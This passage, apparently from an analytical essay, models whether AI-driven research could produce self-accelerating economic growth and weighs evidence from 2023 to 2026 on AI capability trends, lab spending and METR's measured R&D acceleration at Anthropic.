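If these were 2, 0.8 and 0.5, for example, their product would be 0.8 and progress would fade without more people or computers. A small improvement in any of them could change the outcome. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate from limited data that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself but has been getting stronger.

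Full automation of research is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion. If the product is below 1, the percentage improvement shrinks with each generation of machines. I. J. Good thought an explosion would certainly follow once a machine could design better machines. Growth could also accelerate without full automation, as long as better AI raised the output of the people still doing part of the work enough.

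### Reinvesting output in machines

The calculation for the whole economy leaves out a second loop. Better technology also raises output, and people can invest some of it in more machines and more research. Suppose that output is

$$Y = A K^{d},$$

where $K$ is the stock of machines and $d$ is the percentage by which output rises when the stock grows by 1 percent. If people invest constant shares of output in machines and research, both inputs grow as fast as output in the long run. Say that they grow at a rate $g$. Technology then grows at $(\lambda/\beta)\,g$, by the steady-growth formula, and machines contribute $d \times g$, so output grows at

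$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\beta} + d\right) g.$$

If the term in brackets is more than 1, output grows faster than the inputs that produced it. Reinvesting that output makes the inputs grow faster too, so growth accelerates. With $\lambda/\beta$ at 0.32, $d$ has to exceed 0.68 for this to happen.

Today $d$ is about 0.4, capital's share of income, because adding machines helps less and less when the number of workers stays the same. The sum is then 0.72, and growth fades unless the workforce keeps growing. If AI and robots could do every job, building more machines would increase the workforce too. Doubling everything in a factory, workers included, should double its output, so $d$ would be close to 1 and the sum about 1.3. The economy could then accelerate even with a $\beta$ of 3, the faster of the two estimated rates at which ideas get harder to find, because growth would come from building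 more machines as well as from research.

Erdil and Besiroglu find that economic growth could exceed 30 percent a year even with no technological progress, if people saved at least a fifth of their income, a rate common in rich countries. They assume that the human brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second and that software could use chips just as efficiently, which puts the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. If the brain performs ten times as many calculations, people would have to save all of their income for the same growth. However, they also assume that chip prices stay constant. If prices halved every 2.5 years, roughly the pace when they wrote, chips would become ten times cheaper in about eight years. They also leave out the cost of robots for physical work.

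### Tasks, experiments and physical limits

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the main economic objection to self-accelerating growth in a paper first circulated in 2017. If some tasks stay hard to automate and nothing can replace them, they limit growth, which could remain ordinary even if machines did nearly all the work. As everything else gets cheaper, people spend most of their money on the remaining tasks, just as rich countries now spend far more on health care than on food.

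How much a bottleneck matters depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is 0 if one task cannot replace another at all. Suppose that machines do all but a fraction $f$ of tasks at almost no cost, and that workers move to the tasks that are left. In the model that Erdil and Besiroglu use, output rises by a factor of

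$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}.$$

If a tenth of tasks remain and $\sigma$ is 0, output rises tenfold, the limit Amdahl's law would give. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, within the range that studies of the American economy find for machines and workers, output rises 100-fold. With a quarter of tasks remaining and $\sigma$ at a third, it rises eightfold.

These increases happen only once. A 100-fold rise means growth of 36 percent a year if it takes fifteen years but only 6 percent if it takes eighty. The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of the automated work, which would require far more chips than now exist. However, automating the last tasks raises output the most. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by 23 percent, while raising the automated share from eight-tenths to nine-tenths quadruples it. Slow growth after partial automation would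 therefore be poor evidence that growth will be slow later.

Bottlenecks can occur within AI research too. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model that needs two kinds of algorithm, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half the computing, making the first kind ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 to 55. No further improvement to that kind can bring the total below 50. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other kind. They expect AI to help most where researchers can check results easily, such as in making existing models run faster, and less in choosing a new design. An acceleration could also stay narrow, with AI rapidly getting better at optimising algorithms but not at most other work that people pay for.

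Experiments cause a different delay. By one estimate, they used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used the rest. A thousand AI researchers who share a fixed number of chips would soon be waiting for results. Better researchers might choose more informative experiments, but an attempt to measure how well labour can substitute for experimental computing was inconclusive. In medicine, faster data analysis cannot shorten a trial's five-year follow-up. Researchers can run many trials at once but cannot use the results of one to design the next until it ends. In the equation, such delays lower $\lambda$ as effort increases, so a loop that accelerates at first may slow later.

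Physical limits rule out infinite growth, and therefore a true singularity, but they may be too distant to prevent a decade or two of growth at unprecedented rates. The Earth receives roughly a thousand times as much energy from the Sun as people use, and people have built on less than 2 percent of its habitable land. If output grew in proportion to the land built on, it could grow almost 70-fold, which would take about sixteen years at 30 percent a year.

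An obstacle that nobody has thought of may be more likely than any of these. Erdil and Besiroglu note that economic growth has sped up roughly thirtyfold since the agricultural era and that one obstacle, slower population growth, has appeared. From this record alone, they derive a 40 percent chance that another would appear before growth sped up another tenfold. They reduce this figure after considering particular obstacles, but considering known obstacles is little help in judging how likely unknown ones are. For example, people who extrapolated population growth in 1960 did not expect smaller families to end the trend.

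### What Nordhaus, Chollet and Modis infer from past trends

William Nordhaus, the economist who estimated the price of light, looked for early signs of acceleration in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015. He reasoned that if computers were becoming good enough substitutes for everything else in production, productivity growth should be rising, capital's share of income should be approaching 100 percent, and firms should be using more and more capital per unit of output. Most of his tests did not find the predicted trends, and the few trends that moved in the predicted direction were too slow for a singularity to be near.

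More recent figures would change this only a little. Capital's share of American output has risen, but productivity is still growing more slowly than during the computing revival around 2000. Nordhaus's tests seem to have given the right answer for the economy so far. The best objection is that an acceleration would appear late in national accounts, because AI research is a small part of the economy and a feedback loop within it could run for years before it noticeably affected total output.

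Chollet argues that science has advanced at a roughly linear pace even though the number of researchers and the speed of their computers have grown exponentially. He infers that a self-improving AI would stall. In his model, the AI works faster as its knowledge accumulates, but each discovery adds only a fixed fraction of what the previous one added. If the first adds 50 units of knowledge and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total can never exceed 100. The tenth discovery adds less than 0.1 units, and the AI's speed levels off as its knowledge approaches the limit. Progress would accelerate only if computing power grew fast enough to outpace this decline. Otherwise, it would be linear at best.

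Progress stalls in Chollet's model because it assumes a finite supply of knowledge. Chollet concedes that progress would be proportional to effort if the supply were infinite, and that an AI with a large enough supply could improve exponentially at first. New fields open up, but he assumes that their supply is finite too. The idea production function has no such limit. Evidence from AI doesn't suggest that the supply there is nearly exhausted. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026 better algorithms had cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 700-fold.

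His claim about linear progress is harder to answer, because Philippon found the same pattern in productivity. If technology grows linearly while research effort grows exponentially, $\lambda/\beta$ keeps falling towards zero, and the figure of 0.32 overstates its future value. In that case, research alone could not sustain an acceleration. But the economy could still accelerate if machines replaced all workers. Then $d$ would be 1 and output would be $A \times K$, so the stock of machines would grow at a rate proportional to $A$. If the stock grew by 10 percent a year at first, it would grow by 15 percent a year once technology had improved by half. Linear technological progress would be enough to keep raising the growth rate, although output would stay finite at every date. A sceptic who relies on linear progress therefore also has to argue that machines will not replace all workers, or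 that land or energy will run short.

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) tests whether change has accelerated, using 28 milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet. Kurzweil used the same data in his 2005 book. Modis assumes that all the milestones are equally important and that a shorter gap before the next one means faster change. He then fits an exponential and an S-curve to the rate of change as functions of the milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date.

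On the exponential curve, the next five milestones were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with the gaps roughly halving each time. On the S-curve, the next two are due around 2033 and 2078. Modis says that none of the five appeared, because nothing after about 1995 compares with the internet or nuclear energy. He concludes that change has reached its fastest rate and will now slow down.

The failed forecast is good evidence against that particular exponential, which implied infinitely many milestones by the early 2020s. The case for the S-curve is much weaker. Modis acknowledges that both curves fit about equally well except at the latest point, and the S-curve reaches its midpoint exactly where the data end, so almost nothing in the record shows the predicted decline. Someone who counted language models as a milestone would also reject his claim that none has appeared, but the exponential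 would still fail, because there would be one milestone instead of five.

### Why human researchers were the limit

A simpler reason for doubt is that growth in the richest countries stayed near 2 percent a year per person even as electricity, cars and computers changed how people live. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this as a good reason to doubt that any ordinary new technology, including cheap fusion power, will cause explosive growth. They make an exception for AI that can do nearly all human work, because labour is the one major input that people cannot increase by investing more. A company with higher profits can buy more trucks within months, but a country's adult population does not double when its income does.

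For the same reason, stagnation since the 1970s does not by itself disprove the feedback. Firms and governments could expand research only by training more people and drawing them away from other work. The gains from research paid for some of that expansion but could not produce more people, so the loop Kremer described did not resume. Alexander points out that AI might restore it, since money could buy machines that do research. Growth during a period when nobody could buy such machines is weak evidence of how fast research would grow if they could.

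That alone is not enough to expect explosive growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu define as a year in which world output is at least 30 percent above its previous peak. They consider nine objections, including regulation, slow automation and unreliable AI systems, and judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. The combined risk could still be large. If each of the nine had a 10 percent chance of preventing explosive growth and they were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 61 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the obstacles are correlated, which lowers the combined risk, and put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even if AI can do most human tasks. Their estimate rests mostly on judgement, because economists fitted the models to economies in which people did the research.

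The record since 1970 bears on how strong the feedback would have to be. Machines would start from the point human researchers have reached, with the easier discoveries already made. They would therefore face the same return to research, usually estimated at about a third for the whole economy, so AI would have to multiply research effort very quickly or also replace workers in most other jobs.

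## Evidence from AI since 2023

Since about 2023, AI models have been good enough at research to offer some evidence on whether they can multiply research effort that quickly. The evidence comes from tests of the models' abilities, company spending on them, and attempts to measure how much they speed up the people who build the next ones. Companies report many of these figures about themselves, and outsiders can check few of them.

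### How fast the models are improving

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scores of this kind rest on an equation for the chance $P$ that a model with ability $\theta$ succeeds at something of difficulty $b$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $a$ measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Each point of ability multiplies the odds of success, $P/(1-P)$, by the same factor. If five points triple the odds on some test, a model that scores 20 percent will score 43 percent after gaining five points, 69 percent after ten and 87 percent after fifteen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the same equation to build a separate index for mathematics.

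Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no natural zero, so a rise from 150 to 165 cannot be read as 10 percent growth. As with the chess ratings described earlier, a steady rise in points means an exponential rise in odds. The index can still show whether progress has sped up. The table uses Epoch AI's scores.

| Record-setting model | Released | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
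|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 3 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 15 |

OpenAI's o1-mini was one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI estimates the trend since its release at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In another analysis, Epoch divides the data at April 2024 and finds that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The pace roughly doubled in both analyses. It then stayed the same for almost two years, although recent scores are uncertain by about three points in each direction.

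For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, timed skilled people on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In a later update, the doubling time among recent models was about three and a half months.

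Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR measured a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. METR called this the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the longest task in the test takes 30 hours. He guesses from Mythos's other scores that its true 50 percent horizon is about 40 hours and its 80 percent horizon about 6 hours.

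A long horizon is compatible with frequent failure on short tasks. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall smoothly as tasks get longer:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{k}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50 percent horizon and $k$ measures how quickly success falls off. Todd's two guesses imply that $k$ is about 0.73. On the same curve, Mythos would reach 95 percent reliability only on tasks of about 43 minutes or less. An employer who needs reliable work would therefore see much less improvement than the 50 percent horizon suggests, even though the 50 and 95 percent horizons may be growing at the same rate.

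METR's measurements have not become easier since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

### One step or continuing acceleration

The theory of self-accelerating growth predicts a growth rate that keeps rising, so a single increase in 2024 is weak support for it. In April 2026 Epoch tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, by fitting each to early data and checking its predictions for the following six months. On three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's horizons, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

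Several upward-bending curves fit the data nearly as well, so Epoch could not rule out continuing acceleration. Epoch used the logarithms of METR's time horizons, so an exponential curve in those logarithms would mean double exponential growth in the horizons themselves, the kind of growth Kurzweil expected.

Progress on the fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, had not accelerated. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and companies have not trained them for those conditions. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the answers and companies can train models on millions of attempts. Progress on work that is harder to mark may have been slower.

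### What the gains cost

Companies have paid for these steady gains with rapidly growing budgets. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If Anthropic's growth continued at that rate, it alone would be spending $640 billion a year by late 2028. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecast that the largest cloud companies would together invest nearly $700 billion that year.

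Better algorithms also help, though estimates of how much differ widely. Epoch AI calculates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, based on the capabilities of leading models and the computing power used to train them. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold reduction since GPT-2, which is about 2.5-fold a year. The two figures measure different things, since some improvements help large modern models but do little for one as small as GPT-2. Epoch's method also counts every gain that doesn't come from extra computation as better software, even if it comes from better training data.

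Multiplying the growth in spending, chip performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency shows roughly how much each contributes to the total. The table uses Anthropic's spending, the 49 percent annual improvement in chips found earlier, and both estimates for algorithms. Shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of growth | Yearly growth | Share with the high estimate | Share with the low estimate |
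|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | 4-fold | 39% | 51% |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold | 11% | 15% |
| Algorithms | 6- or 2.5-fold | 50% | 34% |

This probably overstates the role of spending, because Anthropic started from a low base and uses part of its computing power to serve customers. Even so, AI resembles the chip industry in that linear gains on the index have required exponential growth in spending. The growth has been much faster in AI, where Anthropic's computing budget quadruples each year, than in chips, where research effort grew 6.8 percent a year.

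As in the chip industry, revenue pays for part of the increase. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German stock-market report, cites Anthropic's prospectus for revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. Computing therefore cost a little under 60 percent of revenue. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Hutcheson concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to stop the growth soon. But Epoch projected in June 2026 that the cloud companies' investment would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep up the pace.

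### How much AI research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that AI companies publish this share regularly, along with how they oversee AI agents and divide up their computing power.

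The share of work done with AI is a poor guide to how much of the progress is due to AI. When help is easy to get, people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an extra chart or tidying a test suite. METR (2026) gives this as one reason that surveys about speed probably exaggerate how much AI adds to the value of someone's work. Anthropic's earlier surveys also had simpler faults. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

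Speeding up one stage of research also moves the delay to another. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it, a problem the company describes as a case of Amdahl's law.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on how much all this speeds up progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on tests, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the models for free.

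METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one.

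METR listed several reasons for doubt. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave accelerations from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, and including models from all developers gave only 1.4-fold. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warning that progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison.

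Catching up with rivals, which is easier than leading, may also explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. On Epoch's public scores, Anthropic's best released model gained about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and about 22 a year from then until June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic began the second period three points behind GPT-5 and ended it slightly ahead of every rival. The ratio also depends on the end date. It falls to 1.5 if the second period is extended to late July, because Anthropic had released nothing better than its June model by then. METR's estimate is more informative than this comparison because METR could include newer models that Anthropic had not released, but outsiders cannot repeat it.

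That is a serious limitation, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

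### From faster research to a feedback loop

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were right, they could be consistent with a 1.7-fold gain for the company under Amdahl's law. If AI did 46 percent of the necessary work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would go 1.7 times as fast. An infinitely fast AI would raise that only to about 1.85, unless it also took over some of the other 54 percent. Much of that 54 percent would probably be waiting for experiments to finish.

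A 1.7-fold gain is also possible without a self-sustaining loop. If AI made every researcher 70 percent more productive and then stopped getting more helpful, progress would at first be 70 percent faster under the idea production function. It would then gradually slow to its old rate as ideas got harder to find.

METR's findings are consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself but getting stronger, though the findings are not conclusive. The staff's estimate of their own productivity had doubled in a few months, which suggests AI's help is still growing. However, METR found the staff used AI mostly as an assistant, and McCandlish says METR does not think AI can yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

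The published estimates have also risen quickly as more data came in. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's document on its model Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. The document for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models. All three figures estimate roughly the same acceleration, so they don't show that research sped up by a quarter in six weeks.

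### Mathematics, chips and colliders

If researchers' time is the main constraint, AI should advance fastest in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that its model scored 98 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and has helped to solve problems that had long been open. The FrontierMath problems have known answers, but a new proof is of little use until it has been checked. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, but mathematicians have to check the rest, and models can write proofs much faster than people can read them.

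AI can help design chips, but it can't yet help with most of what makes them expensive. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and test them, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. It had also made one part of the code for training Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which shortened training by 1 percent. These are small improvements by AI to the hardware and software that AI runs on. Chip factories still take years to build. Epoch AI notes that investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so producing chips much faster would require dramatic changes in the economy.

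Particle physics offers the least for AI to speed up. The LHC is switched off until 2030, and reasoning can't replace new collision data. AI could help more with difficult calculations. Theorists still don't know why two methods of predicting the muon's magnetism disagree, and AI might find the error in one of them. But resolving the disagreement would probably just confirm the Standard Model again.

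### Paid work and household incomes

AI has improved less at ordinary paid work than at mathematics and programming. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's. When the test began, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. Claude Fable 5 later managed 15.8 percent, a sixfold improvement, but still failed on most projects.

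Epoch found a similar gap when it gave six models some of its own staff's work (*Our latest work*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index. Judging progress by the index alone would therefore overestimate how close AI is to replacing workers. If AI did replace them, growth could accelerate even if ideas keep getting harder to find.

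Counts of computer code also do not show whether customers benefit. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's programming tool produces 2.6 million public code changes a week, or 4.5 percent of the total, on GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. A code change may fix a fault that affects thousands of people, or belong to a project that nobody uses. Measuring the benefit would require counting finished products and how much people use them.

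Household incomes cannot yet settle the question. The latest figures are for 2025, before most of the models discussed here existed, and the Census Bureau will publish the 2026 median in the autumn of 2027 if it keeps to its usual schedule. The AI industry is also still small relative to the economy. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, is about 0.2 percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. Even if AI had added 1 percent to the median household's income in a single year, the effect would be hard to detect in a series that rose 2.6 percent in 2025.

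The gains may also reach few households at first. *Anthropic Aktie* cites data from Ramp, a business credit card provider, showing that 1 percent of companies account for 80 percent of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's customers include many technology firms and do not represent the whole economy, but businesses that use AI this heavily employ only a small part of the workforce.

### What forecasters expect

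Forecasters disagree mainly about whether the recent acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz thinks METR's result puts Anthropic several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a 2025 AI Futures Project scenario in which AI takes over AI research. He says AI systems that improve themselves without human help could be less than a year away, based on what he calls a naive extrapolation. OpenAI's own target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

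METR is more cautious. It saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but says it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and has little confidence in the conclusion. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described three possible futures: progress stalls, people keep control while small companies do the work of much larger ones, or AI fully takes over its own development. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening in the data so far, but this is weak evidence against a stall, since an S-curve looks exponential until it begins to flatten.

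Extrapolating from METR's figure is equally unreliable. If the pace of progress doubled every year, it would be eight times the old rate by late 2028, but the data contain only one such doubling, at one company, and the estimate for all developers is lower. Sceptics have also made mistakes. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026, well below METR's central estimate, and that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration either.
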